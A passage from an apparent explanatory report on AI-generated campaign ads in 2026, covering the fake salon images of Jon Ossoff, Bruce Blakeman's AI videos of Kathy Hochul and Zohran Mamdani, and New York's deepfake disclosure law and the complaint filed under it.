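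In these remarks Ossoff objected to the fake images and did not discuss the makeup. That was consistent with his campaign's pledge not to use deepfakes, but it left the spending story unanswered, and conservative writers took it up. In its headline, Twitchy wrote that Ossoff wanted an ad about a "makeup budget" gone, as if he were trying to hide the payments. His critics mocked the payments, which were real, and did not address his complaint about the fake images, so neither side answered the other's stronger point.

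The Senate Leadership Fund responded with the follow-up ad. Solender quotes Front Line Action defending the Michigan ad it sponsored, but quotes no defense from the fund. A supporter of the Ossoff ad could point out that the campaign did pay a makeup artist and that politicians have always had to put up with caricature. They could also argue that a picture of a manicure harms nobody and that the scenes are too silly to deceive anyone.

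The last of these points is the most doubtful. Senators get haircuts and sit in makeup chairs, so a picture of one having his hair dried is believable. It lacks the absurdity of a Tooth Fairy or a candidate rewriting the Book of Genesis. The fund also used the pictures to illustrate a factual claim about spending, which encourages viewers to take them as evidence for that claim.

Buis also objected that Ossoff was in no position to complain. Fact-checkers had faulted two Ossoff ads for quoting Collins out of context. In a 2025 radio interview, Collins had said that tax cuts would help people "get off of Medicaid, get off of Social Security" and return to work, and the ads turned this into a wish to "push you off Social Security". The criticism has merit, although it does not make the salon pictures any more accurate. "Push" implies that people would lose benefits against their will, while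 Collins was talking about people who no longer needed them. The ads could have misled retirees about something important to their vote, whereas the salon pictures misled viewers about something trivial.

Buis also contrasted Ossoff's accusations that Collins misused tax dollars with Ossoff's own spending on a "seemingly unnecessary service". Ossoff's donors, not taxpayers, paid for the makeup.

### What the stations could have done

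An outside group paid for the ad, so the no-censorship rule did not apply and Georgia's television stations could refuse it. A station could also have told the fund it would air the man on the forklift but not the salon pictures.

Nothing suggests that a station used this freedom. In Grabien's transcript, Ossoff's demand is not addressed to any broadcaster. Solender, Buis and Torpy mention neither a letter to stations from Ossoff's lawyers nor a station that dropped the ad, and Solender's article appeared more than six weeks after the release.

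Stations had little reason to refuse the ads, because a defamation suit over the pictures would have been weak. Ossoff would have had trouble arguing that pictures of him getting a manicure damaged his reputation in the legal sense. As a public official, he would also have had to prove that the people responsible knew a statement was false or had serious doubts about it. If anyone had challenged the spending claim, the fund could have produced the filings and the Free Beacon story.

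Refusing the ad would also have cost stations money. For the 60 days before a general election, federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest advertising rates, while outside groups pay market rates. That period began on September 4, the day the ad came out. The Senate Leadership Fund was also a valuable customer. One Georgia station's public file for 2020, in the FCC's *Political Files*, holds 39 documents for the fund, more than for any of the groups listed near it. Broadcasters keep these files to show the public who bought political time and at what price, but they don't have to record whether the pictures in an ad are real.

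The ads carried no AI disclosure, and Georgia did not require one. The first ad came out 60 days before the election. Unlike the Collins video, it would have fallen within the 90-day period in the state's failed deepfake bills.

A clear label would spoil a faked confession, but it would have done little harm to the forklift ad. That ad is funny because of the actor's disgust and the idea of a senator with a mascara habit, and both would still be funny with the words "AI-generated image" under the picture. Viewers would have lost the impression that someone had photographed Ossoff at a salon, but the fund didn't need that impression if it wanted only the joke.

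### Funny, deceptive or demeaning

Conservative commentators enjoyed the ads, and enjoyed Ossoff's reaction even more. In the headline of *Hilarious*, a RedState post, Arama (2026) wrote that Ossoff "flips out", and Sam J. added "LOL". These posts show how committed Republicans received the joke, but they are weak evidence of a wider response. One company, Townhall Media, owns RedState, Twitchy and Townhall, where the "Pretty Boy" label appeared in July.

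Torpy thought the ad was ridiculous for other reasons, mainly that everyone on television wears makeup, including Republicans. President Trump reportedly keeps containers of a Swiss brand close by. Torpy wrote that the ad "reeks of a flailing candidate closing his eyes and trying to land ..." though the fund had made it, not Collins. He asked Collins's campaign what foundation, if any, the candidate used, and got no reply. Ossoff's campaign replied that the senator faced a desperate opponent.

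The column mentions the AI pictures only briefly. Torpy was bothered less by the fakery than by the message that Ossoff is "kind of a girly man". On this reading, the ad would be demeaning even if its pictures were genuine. The line about outspending "the ladies" depends on the idea that makeup is proper for women and shameful for men, and it also mocks the women in Congress.

Ossoff objected that the ads were deceptive. Solender's article takes a similar view, citing the Georgia ads as some of its evidence that earlier warnings about deepfakes were coming true. A disclosure would have dealt with most of the deception but not the mockery, which the First Amendment protects and voters can judge for themselves. The deception was also fairly mild compared with the shutdown video, because a voter who believed Ossoff once had a facial would learn nothing about how he would govern.

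### The result in Georgia

Ossoff won a second term on November 3 with 59 percent of the vote to Collins's 41 percent, a margin of about 755,000 votes. Some election-night reports gave his share as 62 percent, based on an early count. Trump had carried Georgia in 2024. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *U.S. Sen. Jon Ossoff cruises to reelection over Republican Mike Collins* that the race was "a walk in the park for the incumbent", though many had expected it to be the most competitive Senate race in the country.

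Collins lost despite the ads, but the result is poor evidence of how they affected voters' opinions. He was in trouble before most people could have seen them. In the week that Torpy's column appeared, the Wall Street Journal was already describing the campaign as having gone "disastrously wrong", and Collins faced ethics allegations and questions about offensive posts by former aides. Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Democrats score early win with Jon Ossoff over Mike Collins in Georgia* that Republicans moved resources to other states as Ossoff's lead in the polls grew. An ad could have taken a point or two from Ossoff, or won him some sympathy, and the effect would not be detectable in an 18-point margin. Democrats also did well elsewhere on the Georgia ballot, with Keisha Lance Bottoms winning the governor's race the same night.

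## Bruce Blakeman's ads showing Hochul and Mamdani

The best-known AI-edited ads in New York came from the campaign of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican nominee for governor. Blakeman, an ally of President Trump, was the executive of suburban Nassau County on Long Island. He was running against Kathy Hochul, a Democrat who had been governor since 2021. Many of his videos also show Zohran Mamdani, the Democratic mayor of New York City, who was not on the ballot.

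Between January 1 and July 17, 2026, Blakeman posted at least 17 videos that appear to contain AI-generated content, according to Newsday's *Blakeman is releasing generative AI campaign videos* (2026).

### From a cartoon to a fake confession

In May the campaign posted a *South Park*-style cartoon about green energy rules. In it, Hochul and Mamdani face an angry town hall. Mamdani says higher utility costs are "actually a good thing because they encourage behavior change", and Hochul adds that the transition "may cause temporary hardship". Neither of them said this, and the campaign used AI to recreate their voices, according to City & State's *Hochul said what???* (2026). The post had no AI disclosure until the magazine asked about it. The campaign then added a "Made with AI" tag to the post, but not to the video.

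A video from around the start of June shows a muscular Blakeman in a New York Knicks jersey. He steals the ball from Hochul and Mamdani, leaps over the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, and dunks. Campbell (2026) noticed in *Blakeman and Trump's anti-Hochul AI images are no slam dunk* that the game clock runs upward and the crowd chants something like "Slakeman". The video has a small "AI" in the top right corner. Newsday found no disclosure in another basketball video, dated June 13.

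The one-minute ad that Blakeman posted on X on July 7 is more realistic and gives Hochul much more to say. Text on the screen reads, "We asked AI what a truthful Kathy Hochul ad would look like." An AI-made Hochul walks through several settings and confesses to something in each. Hannity Staff's *Bruce Blakeman Releases AI Kathy Hochul Campaign Ad* (2026), on the website of the conservative broadcaster Sean Hannity, describes each scene.

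In a hotel lobby full of immigrants waiting to check in, the fake Hochul says the state gave "illegal migrants" luxury accommodation. In a park lined with homeless people, she says the state raised taxes by $8 billion for programs such as free healthcare for sex workers. She appears among wind turbines and then at a formal donor reception, where she says foreign companies got energy contracts and New Yorkers got higher bills, "but I get invited to all the best donor dinners now."

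Outside a police precinct, she says "we ended cash bail" to stop punishing people who commit brutal crimes, "like this nice young man". The tattooed man beside her asks, "Want some crack?" The ad ends with her urging voters to keep New York "unsafe and unaffordable", followed by a mock campaign sign for "Criminals, Cronies, and Illegal Immigrants for Hochul".

The on-screen text discloses that AI was involved but also calls the content truthful. The word "asked" suggests that a chatbot came up with the confession by itself. But the campaign probably supplied the fake Hochul's lines, because they closely follow the accusations in Blakeman's accompanying post, including the $8 billion, the tolls and the bail law.

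### Robbers, gamblers and the Tooth Fairy

Another video in Newsday's count shows an invented drug dealer, undocumented immigrant and energy executive endorsing Hochul. Cruz (2026) reported in the New York Post article *Bruce Blakeman has defiant message for Dems angry about his AI ads* that by August 12 the series also showed Hochul robbing a bank and playing poker with Mamdani for taxpayers' money.

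On September 1 Blakeman posted a 43-second video that imitates American commercials for prescription medicine, which typically show contented people enjoying gentle hobbies. *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video* (Cole, 2026) describes scenes of Hochul and Mamdani gardening together, riding bikes and "vaguely colluding" to make the state unaffordable. Blakeman's post says the two think "delusion pills" can cure the high cost of living. It lists "real side effects", including 48 utility rate increases, and promises to remove state income tax on the first $50,000 a person earns.

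The Tooth Fairy ad followed in mid-October, also on Blakeman's X account.

Newsday found that many of the campaign's videos with AI-made people had a disclosure at the end, but some had none. The campaign did not answer questions about its policy. Disclosures at the end are easy to miss on social media, where people often scroll on after a few seconds.

### Posts, paid ads and volunteers

News reports call these videos ads, but the campaign published them as posts on its social media accounts (Kovac, 2026, *State Democratic chair files complaint against Blakeman over AI campaign ads*). None of the reports mentions a television station that aired one, so the no-censorship rule for broadcasters probably never applied.

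Blakeman launched a digital advertising campaign on August 26, but Fingerlakes1.com's *Blakeman launches digital ad targeting Hochul over remarks* (2026) reports that it was about Hochul's comments on Black children and computer skills.

Free posts make sense for a candidate with less money than his opponent. A campaign can publish many, see which ones spread and rely on journalists to describe the others. Some of Blakeman's videos also cost the campaign nothing to make. Walter Shub, a 40-year-old software engineer who didn't work for the campaign, made the early June basketball video and several others in his spare time. The campaign called such helpers its "digital army".

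Shub told Campbell that he abhors deepfakes that trick viewers into believing someone said something they didn't, and he compared his own work to old political cartoons. The basketball video fits that comparison, but the *South Park* video and the July 7 ad are closer to the deepfakes he abhors because both use a copy of Hochul's voice to speak new sentences.

Solender reports that allied super PACs also used AI against Hochul, with varying degrees of disclosure, but does not name them. At least one new group entered the race late. Clark (2026) reported on August 24, in *Trump allies launch new pro-Blakeman super PAC*, that its leaders had strong ties to Trump and to former congressman George Santos. The July, September and October videos all came from Blakeman's own account.

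### Why Mamdani appears in the videos

Registered Democrats outnumber Republicans in New York by about two to one, so Blakeman needed independents and some Democrats to win, especially in the suburbs and upstate. Hochul comes from Buffalo and has a reputation as a moderate, while Mamdani is a democratic socialist whose support is concentrated in New York City. If voters who distrusted Mamdani came to think of the two as a team, they might turn against Hochul as well.

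Mamdani also divided Democrats over Israel. In October, on the third anniversary of the Hamas attack on Israel, he issued a statement that called the attack "horrific" and accused Israel of an "ongoing genocide" in Gaza. The statement infuriated some members of his party, according to CBS News' *Mamdani continues to condemn Israeli government after criticism for Oct. 7 statement*. None of Blakeman's main AI videos mentions Israel, but voters already angry with Mamdani could react to seeing him in them anyway.

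Most of the accusations in the videos are about money. Grant Reeher, a political scientist at Syracuse University, had said Blakeman should focus on pocketbook issues that might appeal to independents (Maxwell School's *Reeher Quoted in Gothamist Article on Bruce Blakeman's Run for NY Governor* (2026)).

Putting Mamdani in these scenes makes him look responsible for decisions he didn't make. He became mayor on January 1, 2026, and New York's mayor does not set electricity or gas rates. A state commission, whose members the governor nominates, approves the increases that utilities request. It is fair to ask Hochul about the 48 rate increases during her time as governor, but the September video presents Mamdani as also to blame, though he had no vote on any of them.

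### The real alliance

Hochul and Mamdani were allies, but more cautious ones than the ad showing them on bicycles suggested. Hochul did not endorse Mamdani until almost three months after he won the Democratic primary for mayor in June 2025. He had campaigned on higher income taxes for the rich, which she opposed. When she spoke at his rally in Queens that October, the crowd chanted "Tax the rich" at her.

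Hochul and Mamdani had more in common on childcare, which both wanted to make universal. In mid-October 2026, about a week after the dispute over Israel, Mamdani released a television ad for Hochul. He called her "the real deal for New Yorkers" and Blakeman "a bad apple", and criticized Blakeman's positions on Medicaid cuts, immigration enforcement and childcare. The release coincided with a joint event in East New York, Brooklyn, and Mamdani was expected to campaign with her in the city before the vote, according to 710 WOR's *Mamdani Backs Hochul With New Campaign Ad* (2026). Blakeman replied that neither could be trusted. He said he also supported universal childcare but questioned paying for it when parents don't work.

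The ad suggests that Hochul's side expected Mamdani to win her more votes in the city than he would lose her elsewhere. It also gave Blakeman real footage of the mayor and governor as partners, which his videos had invented. He could have made his case against the partnership with that footage, their shared childcare policy and the 2025 endorsement. AI let him start months earlier and show the two doing whatever he chose.

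### "Everybody knows it's AI"

On August 10 the chair of the state Democratic Party filed a complaint about the videos under New York's disclosure law. Blakeman responded the same day at a campaign stop in Queens. "Everybody knows it's AI, and it's funny," he said, and told his critics to get a life. In July he had told a television reporter that a candidate in such a large state has to use "every tool in the toolbox" and that campaigns had used comedy since George Washington's time (ABC7 New York's *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads* (2026)).

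Whether all viewers can tell that the videos are fake depends on the scene and on whether they see the whole video or only a clip.

| Scene | Could it pass for real? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blakeman dunks over his opponents | No | The feat is impossible and the errors are visible |
| Hochul robs a bank | No | Such a crime would have been the biggest news in the country |
| The Tooth Fairy runs out of cash | No | She does not exist |
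| A man offers crack outside a precinct | Very unlikely | Hochul has just praised him as an example of a brutal criminal |
| Hochul and Mamdani play poker | Only as a still | Politicians do play cards, but not with tax money |
| Hochul and Mamdani garden and ride bikes | Yes, as a still or silent clip | Politicians often pose like this for photographers |
| Hochul speaks in a hotel lobby | Yes, as a silent clip | Governors visit places like this |
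| Hochul attends a donor dinner | Yes, as a still or silent clip | Governors attend many such dinners |
| Hochul and Mamdani speak at a cartoon town hall | The voices could | The lines sound like a real defense of energy policy |

Blakeman is right about the most outlandish scenes, and about most of the July 7 ad if people watch it with the sound on. No governor would ask voters to keep the state unsafe, so few viewers would need a label to tell that the request is fake.

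The donor dinner is a harder case. Like the pictures of Ossoff at a salon, it shows a politician doing something ordinary that could easily have happened. The images show only a governor among wealthy guests, but in the audio the fake Hochul connects energy contracts for foreign companies to her dinner invitations, which amounts to a charge of corruption. A viewer can know that Hochul never said the line and still believe that something like it is true.

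The picture of Hochul as a *South Park* character is the least realistic, but the words that go with it are the most believable. A cartoon can use genuine audio, and supporters of higher energy prices do argue that higher prices change people's behavior. Sarah Steiner, an election lawyer, told City & State that the average viewer could reasonably take the voices for real recordings. "If you have to be that discerning to understand that it isn't real," she said, the video is misleading whether or not anyone calls it satire.

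ABC7 New York showed some of the ads to voters. One voter said the makers were "using AI to trick people". Another was bothered but said everybody else was doing it. The reporter was asking about AI ads, so these reactions can't show whether the voters would have recognized the AI on their own.

Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University who studies campaigns' use of AI, partly supported Blakeman, telling Newsday that ads like these aim to provoke an emotional reaction, not to fool people. Blakeman, somewhat inconsistently, described the videos as harmless comedy but also said Democrats objected to them because they were "so effective". A joke can also be effective, but if it changes votes, it matters whether the accusation in it is accurate.

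### The charge of lying

Hochul's campaign said Blakeman had "resorted to straight up lying to New Yorkers" and nicknamed him "Bruce Fakeman", but its statement didn't identify a false claim. The campaign also accused him of raising property taxes, letting violent crime rise and running an "armed MAGA militia", and added that "he did all that in real life".

If viewers understand that a scene is a joke, the scene itself isn't a lie. The charge of lying is more convincing for some of the accusations the scenes are based on, which Blakeman also made in his own name. Alongside the July 7 ad, he wrote that Hochul had "ended cash bail so violent criminals walk free".

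That is wrong. Governor Andrew Cuomo signed the bail law in 2019, when Hochul was lieutenant governor, and as governor she later signed changes that gave judges more power to hold people before trial. The law also ended cash bail only for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, and judges could still set it for most violent felonies. A man arrested for selling a small amount of crack would usually go home without paying bail, so the ad's punchline describes the law more accurately than its earlier line about brutal crimes.

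Other lines have some basis in fact. New York City put migrants in hotels starting in 2022, and the state paid part of the cost, though few of the rooms were luxurious. The state has also awarded offshore wind contracts to Norwegian and Danish companies. Blakeman's post says that tolls and fares rose 21 times but doesn't list the increases, so readers can't tell whether one decision to raise tolls on several bridges counts as one increase or several.

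Comedy makes these claims harder to answer. If a governor responds to a joke about crack by correcting the history of the bail law, she will seem humorless, but if she ignores the joke, the claim goes unanswered. Hochul replied better in June, when Trump and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas also posted AI images of themselves beating her at basketball. She said she was surprised to learn that the two men, who both oppose letting transgender women play in women's sports, supported men and women competing in the same sport.

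The accusation of lying doesn't seem to have given Hochul an advantage on honesty. In an August poll of likely voters, she led Blakeman by 49 percent to 39, and more voters thought she would make prices affordable. But his net score for being "honest" was better than hers, and so were his scores on the poll's three other character traits (Siena Research Institute's *Siena Poll Of Likely New York State Voters*). Voters usually know a governor's faults better than a challenger's, which may explain much of the difference.

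### Whether Hochul's side used AI

Newsday reported in July that Hochul's campaign had not used AI-generated figures in its ads. Hughes (2026) reported the same in August in *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*. These reports don't rule out less visible uses of AI, such as drafting scripts.

In May, Hochul's campaign prepared a satirical ad mocking Blakeman's "armed MAGA militia", its name for a Nassau County program that recruits civilians with pistol licenses as volunteer emergency deputies. A recruitment notice said the volunteers would protect life and property in an emergency, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul campaign mocks Blakeman's 'armed MAGA militia' in new attack ad* (2026). "Militia" is a loaded word that could give viewers an exaggerated idea of the program, but the program exists and they could look it up. A more traditional ad in October showed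 an emergency physician responding to Blakeman's own remarks about Medicaid (Fingerlakes1.com's *Hochul campaign ad targets Blakeman over Medicaid cuts* (2026)).

Other New York Democrats had been less restrained. An adviser to Representative Elise Stefanik, a Republican, told the Washington Examiner that Blake Gendebien, a congressional candidate, had used "sexist" AI imagery of Stefanik in a digital ad. Cuomo, a Democrat who ran for mayor as an independent in 2025, had attacked Mamdani with an AI video that critics called racist and Islamophobic. His campaign quickly deleted the video and called the posting an accident.

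### The result in New York

Hochul won on November 3 with 60 percent of the vote to Blakeman's 40, a margin of about 1.2 million votes. The Associated Press called the race at 9 p.m., as the polls closed (*Democrat Kathy Hochul wins reelection for governor in New York*, 2026). Four years earlier, she had beaten the Republican Lee Zeldin by only six points.

Blakeman was already ten points behind in the August poll, after months of AI videos, and he lost by almost 20. The videos didn't rescue him, but a Republican in New York might have lost by a similar margin without them, because 2026 was a strong year for Democrats across the country. Peter Loge, who directs a project on ethics in political communication at George Washington University, suggested to Newsday in July that being behind might lead candidates to use such videos. He said candidates who feel they are losing are more likely to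 try new techniques "because they've got nothing to lose".

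## The complaint against Blakeman under New York's disclosure law

On August 10, 2026, Jay Jacobs, chair of the New York State Democratic Party, asked the State Board of Elections to act against Blakeman's AI videos, arguing that many lacked a notice required by state law. Whether they needed one depends on subdivision 5 of section 14-106 of the Election Law, which Hochul and the Legislature added in the 2024 state budget.

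### What counts as materially deceptive

New York's notice requirement applies only to "materially deceptive media", so not every ad made with AI needs a notice. The New York State Senate's *Political communication* sets three conditions for that label. The image, video or recording must be "visually or audibly indistinguishable from reality to a reasonable person". It must show something that didn't happen, or significantly change something that did. And someone must have made or altered it with AI or other software, so a fake photograph made with ordinary editing tools counts too.

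Blakeman's videos plainly used AI to show invented events, so only their realism is open to dispute. Because the law includes the words "or audibly", a convincing fake voice can meet the realism condition even if nobody would believe the picture.

The disclosure rule applies to any person, campaign, company or organization that publishes a political communication containing such media. This includes outside groups, and the rule applies all year, not only in the last weeks before a vote. The "paid for by" rule in the same section applies when a political committee spends money on a communication. The AI rule doesn't mention spending, so free posts on X appear to count.

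The publisher must also have "actual knowledge" that the media is materially deceptive. Legislators narrowed the original wording, "knows or should know", later in 2024, as LegiScan's *NY S09678* shows. The change protects a local party club that shares a video without realizing it is fake, but it gives much less protection to a campaign that made the video or knows the volunteer who did. Blakeman could still argue that he knew the videos were artificial but never thought they could deceive a reasonable person.

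### The notice and the exemptions

For visual media, the notice must read "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated". It must be easy to read, in the same language as the ad, and no smaller than the ad's other text. The law sets no minimum time on screen and no rule for where in a video the notice goes. A notice at the very end, where many of Blakeman's videos had one, could comply if the wording and size were right. In audio ads, a speaker must read the notice at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes in a longer recording.

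The required sentence doesn't mention AI, and "manipulated" suggests that someone altered a real recording. "Made with AI" would be more informative to viewers of a fully generated video, but the law doesn't use that wording.

The law exempts satire and parody, news reports that acknowledge doubts about the material, platforms that only carry someone else's content, and broadcasters or streaming services that have told ad buyers about the disclosure rules. It also doesn't require anyone to edit or label an ad where federal law forbids it, which protects a television station that must run a candidate's ad unchanged under the no-censorship rule.

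The law does not define satire. It exempts "materially deceptive media that constitutes satire or parody", where "materially deceptive" means realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. An obvious cartoon doesn't need the exemption because it isn't materially deceptive. The exemption matters only for jokes that people could mistake for the real thing, which are also the hardest to judge.

### Who can enforce the law

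A candidate whose voice or likeness appears in an unlabeled deepfake can ask the state supreme court, New York's main trial court, to stop its distribution and award court costs and lawyers' fees. The law doesn't provide for damages, and the section sets no fine for a missing notice. Courts must give these cases priority. A judge must grant a preliminary order if the candidate is more likely than not to win the case and a workable remedy is available for the upcoming election. To win the case, the candidate needs "clear and convincing evidence" that the media was materially deceptive, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

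Hochul could have sued under this provision, but none of the reports on the dispute mentions a lawsuit by her. A suit would have drawn more attention to the videos, and losing it would have given Blakeman a court ruling in his favor. Mamdani appears in many of the same videos but probably could not have sued, because he wasn't a candidate in 2026.

Jacobs, who was neither a candidate nor depicted in the videos, complained to the Board of Elections. Its Division of Election Law Enforcement oversees compliance with the disclosure rule. In July, Newsday asked the division whether it had investigated any violations and got no answer.

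### Proposals for a ban

The AI provisions were unchanged as of January 1, 2026, the date of FindLaw's version. In her State of the State address that month, Hochul proposed going further by stopping campaigns from spreading AI-generated images of people without their consent in the 90 days before an election, Newsday reported. State senator Kristen Gonzalez, who had already passed legislation on AI in politics, supported the idea, according to the Queens Eagle's *Hochul wants to ban AI in political campaigns*.

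WSHU's *As Hochul posts AI images of herself* (2026) presents two objections. Nadine Strossen, a legal scholar, said the Constitution protects offensive speech whether it is made with AI or spoken by a human. Benji Federman, a Republican county chair, said the technology helps candidates who can't afford the consultants that well-funded Democrats hire. According to the headline, Hochul was also posting AI images at the time, but they were of herself, so the proposed consent rule would have allowed them.

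In March, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel introduced a bill with a longer period, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the election law* (2026). It would ban materially deceptive media from the first day candidates can collect petition signatures until the day after the election, if the publisher lacks the written consent of the people shown and intends to influence the result. The bill would keep the satire exemption and would not take effect until 2027. Another Assembly bill, requested by Assemblymember Sarahana Shrestha, would replace the duty to disclose with a ban and drop the requirement of actual knowledge.

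Hughes reported on the day Jacobs complained that New York had no law against AI in campaign ads, only the disclosure rule. The 90-day period in Hochul's proposed ban would have begun on August 5, too late to cover the *South Park*-style cartoon in May or the fake Hochul confession of July 7. Vanel's longer period would have covered both, but Blakeman could still have called them satire.

### What Jacobs alleged

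Before Democrats used the law against Blakeman, the Washington Examiner had raised it against Blake Gendebien, the Democratic congressional candidate whose AI video mocked Elise Stefanik, though its article quoted the superseded "should know" wording.

City & State's *State Democratic Party files formal complaint over Blakeman's AI use* (2026) gives the fullest account of Jacobs's letter. Jacobs wrote that a "myriad" of ads used Hochul's image, "manipulating it to say and do things that she has not". He added that, "according to the media", the campaign did not consistently include the required disclaimer.

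The published passages of the complaint don't name any specific ad. That is a weakness, because the law applies to each communication separately and some of Blakeman's videos are far more realistic than others. A dated list of posts that lacked the required notice would have given the board something more specific to rule on. News reports provide some of those details.

| Video | Notice reported | Problem if the law required a notice |
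|---|---|---|
| *South Park*-style cartoon, May | None at first, then "Made with AI" on the post | Wrong wording, and not in the video |
| Blakeman dunks, around June 1 | Small "AI" in a corner | Wrong wording |
| Knicks game, June 13 | None | No notice |
| Fake Hochul confession, July 7 | Text beginning "We asked AI" | Wrong wording |
| Video posted on August 10 | None | No notice |
| Medicine commercial, September 1 | Sponsor statement only | No AI notice |

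The September video came out after the complaint. The table can't show which videos broke the law, because a missing notice is a violation only if the video is materially deceptive and not satire. The basketball videos probably don't meet the realism condition.

### The argument about public money

Jacobs also objected to the campaign's use of public matching funds. New York gives participating candidates for governor six dollars for every dollar of donations between $5 and $250, up to $3.5 million. On March 31 the Public Campaign Finance Board disqualified Blakeman's campaign from receiving the funds because he had left his running mate, Todd Hood, off a new form, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY GOP Governor Candidate Sues Board for Campaign Funding Loss* (2026). Blakeman sued the board and won.

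Jacobs told the Board of Elections that it could not let a campaign "repeatedly flout the Election Law" and collect matching funds "in furtherance of this subversion". To prove that the campaign did this, Jacobs would have to show that particular ads were unlawful and that public money helped pay for them. The published parts of the letter show neither. Posting on X can be free, and Campbell found that Walter Shub, the volunteer who made several of the videos, did not seek payment.

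Matching funds could still have helped indirectly, by paying other bills and freeing private donations for AI videos. But by that reasoning, almost any violation by a publicly financed campaign would be a misuse of public money. Looking for invoices for specific videos would make more sense.

On October 7, Jacobs filed a separate complaint about the campaign's finance reports. Hughes (2026), in *Democrats file complaint against Bruce Blakeman over campaign finance reports*, describes thousands of apparent duplicates in a list of contributions. The entries totaled more than $460,000, but only about $168,000 if each contribution was counted once. The campaign said the duplicates appeared because the state had made it split the report into several files, and it promised a corrected version.

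In this second complaint, which did not concern AI labels, Jacobs asked the Public Campaign Finance Board to withhold further payments to Blakeman, but Blakeman had received $1.1 million two days earlier and reached the program's limit. *NY Democrats ask board to halt Blakeman campaign matching funds* (2026) notes that the request was not a finding that any payment had been improper.

### Blakeman's two defenses

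Campaign spokesperson Madison Spanodemos gave a political response on August 10, saying Hochul was "begging Jay Jacobs to run interference" to distract voters from taxes and utility bills. She had given a legal answer in May, when City & State asked about the *South Park* video: "This video is satire and requires no legal disclaimer." She said the campaign had added one anyway because it had "absolutely nothing to hide".

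Blakeman's claim that "everybody knows it's AI" amounts to a different defense from satire. If every reasonable viewer can tell that a video is fake, it isn't materially deceptive and needs no exemption. The satire defense is needed only if the video could fool a reasonable viewer. Blakeman's lawyers could argue both, with satire as the fallback. Neither would excuse a realistic scene that contains a false accusation and no joke.

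### How the law applies to the *South Park* video

The *South Park* video is a useful test because its pictures and its sound support opposite conclusions about whether the law applies. The campaign published it to criticize Hochul's and Mamdani's energy policies, which makes it a political communication. It used AI to recreate their voices, and the town hall never took place. The campaign knew both facts when it posted the video.

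The pictures are not realistic. Blakeman could argue that a court should judge the video as a whole, and that no reasonable person would take a crude cartoon for a record of a real meeting. But the legal definition includes audio, and the cloned voices are the most believable part of the video.

People can laugh at a cartoon and still believe its soundtrack is real, so the video's humor doesn't answer the point about the voices. Humor is much more helpful in arguing for the parody exemption, because the video ridicules two politicians in the style of *South Park*, which is famous for mocking public figures. Sarah Steiner, the election lawyer who thought the voices could mislead an average viewer, said a campaign can't simply call something controversial a parody. That is true, but the video's style and ridicule also support the claim that it is one.

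Blakeman would probably win on this video. Hochul would need clear and convincing evidence that the video was materially deceptive, and even then the exemption could apply. Her best argument would be that the cloned voices are a separate piece of media whose lines, taken alone, contain no joke. A judge might accept this, but would have to consider the cartoon's dialogue apart from the cartoon.

A Colorado case gives Blakeman some support, though it doesn't bind New York. In November a Colorado hearing officer dismissed a complaint about an AI-generated video showing a state senator as a grocery cashier, ruling that the video was parody and satire, according to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026).

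If the satire defense failed, the "Made with AI" tag would not protect the campaign. The tag lacks the required wording. It is also part of the post, not the video, so it would not appear if someone downloaded the video and shared it elsewhere.

The September medicine commercial is a closer case. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes an opening in which Mamdani and Hochul introduce themselves while strolling through a sunny park, as politicians do in ordinary ads. Later a narrator calls Hochul "the political delusion pill". People who watch all 43 seconds should recognize a parody of a drug commercial, but those who see only the opening may not. The law has no rule about excerpts. Since the campaign published the whole video, a court would probably judge it as a whole, and the satire defense would again be strong.

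The July 7 confession is similar. Humor is a weaker defense for its line about energy contracts and donor dinners than for its absurd lines. But that line is part of a longer joke, and the exemption does not require every accusation in a satire to be true.

### No decision before the election

The Board of Elections declined to comment when Jacobs filed the complaint. As of early December 2026, a month after the election, no decision by the board, its enforcement division or a court is on record.

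The campaign did not start labeling its videos consistently either. Kovac found no disclaimer on a video posted the same day as the complaint. Three weeks later, the medicine commercial displayed the words "paid for by Blakeman for New York" throughout, but no notice about AI. The campaign could evidently have displayed an AI notice the same way, and omitting it is consistent with the campaign's view that satire doesn't need one.

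The board may also have had constitutional doubts, but it gave no explanation. By July, no court had tested New York's disclosure rule. That month Thomas Healy, a law professor at Seton Hall, told Newsday that someone would probably challenge such laws and that courts might strike them down. Francesca Procaccini of Vanderbilt thought courts might accept the laws because courts have upheld disclosure rules for campaign finance. In September a federal judge barred Montana from enforcing its AI ad law against a former legislator and a political committee (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). New York's law exempts satire, which makes it easier to defend than the California law that required a label even on parody.

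A decision now would come too late for 2026 voters. Hochul has already won, and the law's court orders are meant to protect people in an upcoming election. The board could still help future campaigns of both parties by explaining how it interprets satire and whether a notice at the end of a video or a tag on a social media post meets the disclosure requirement.

The money could also matter after the election, because the Public Campaign Finance Board audits participating campaigns and can demand repayment of misspent funds. Investigators shouldn't have to rely on old social media posts for evidence, because Section 14-106 requires campaigns to file copies of their ads with their post-election finance reports, and the board must keep the copies for a year.

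## Michael Lee's ad against Jessica Bichler

In August 2026, Michael Lee, a Republican state senator in North Carolina, released an ad with AI-generated video of his Democratic opponent, Jessica Bichler. Bichler objected strongly, even though the ad had a label and showed a physically impossible scene. In New York, the dispute was over whether Blakeman's videos needed a label and whether they could fool a reasonable viewer.

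Lee represented District 7, which covers most of New Hanover County, on the state's southeastern coast, but excludes part of downtown Wilmington. Bichler teaches yoga and owns the studio Wilmington Yoga.

### A close seat with a history of attack ads

Lee lost the seat, then numbered District 9, by a few hundred votes in 2018 and narrowly won it back in 2020. In 2022 he beat the Democrat Marcia Morgan by about two percentage points. The two candidates spent more than $3 million that year, much of it on attack ads, according to WHQR's *Sunday Edition* (2026), a column from Wilmington's public radio station.

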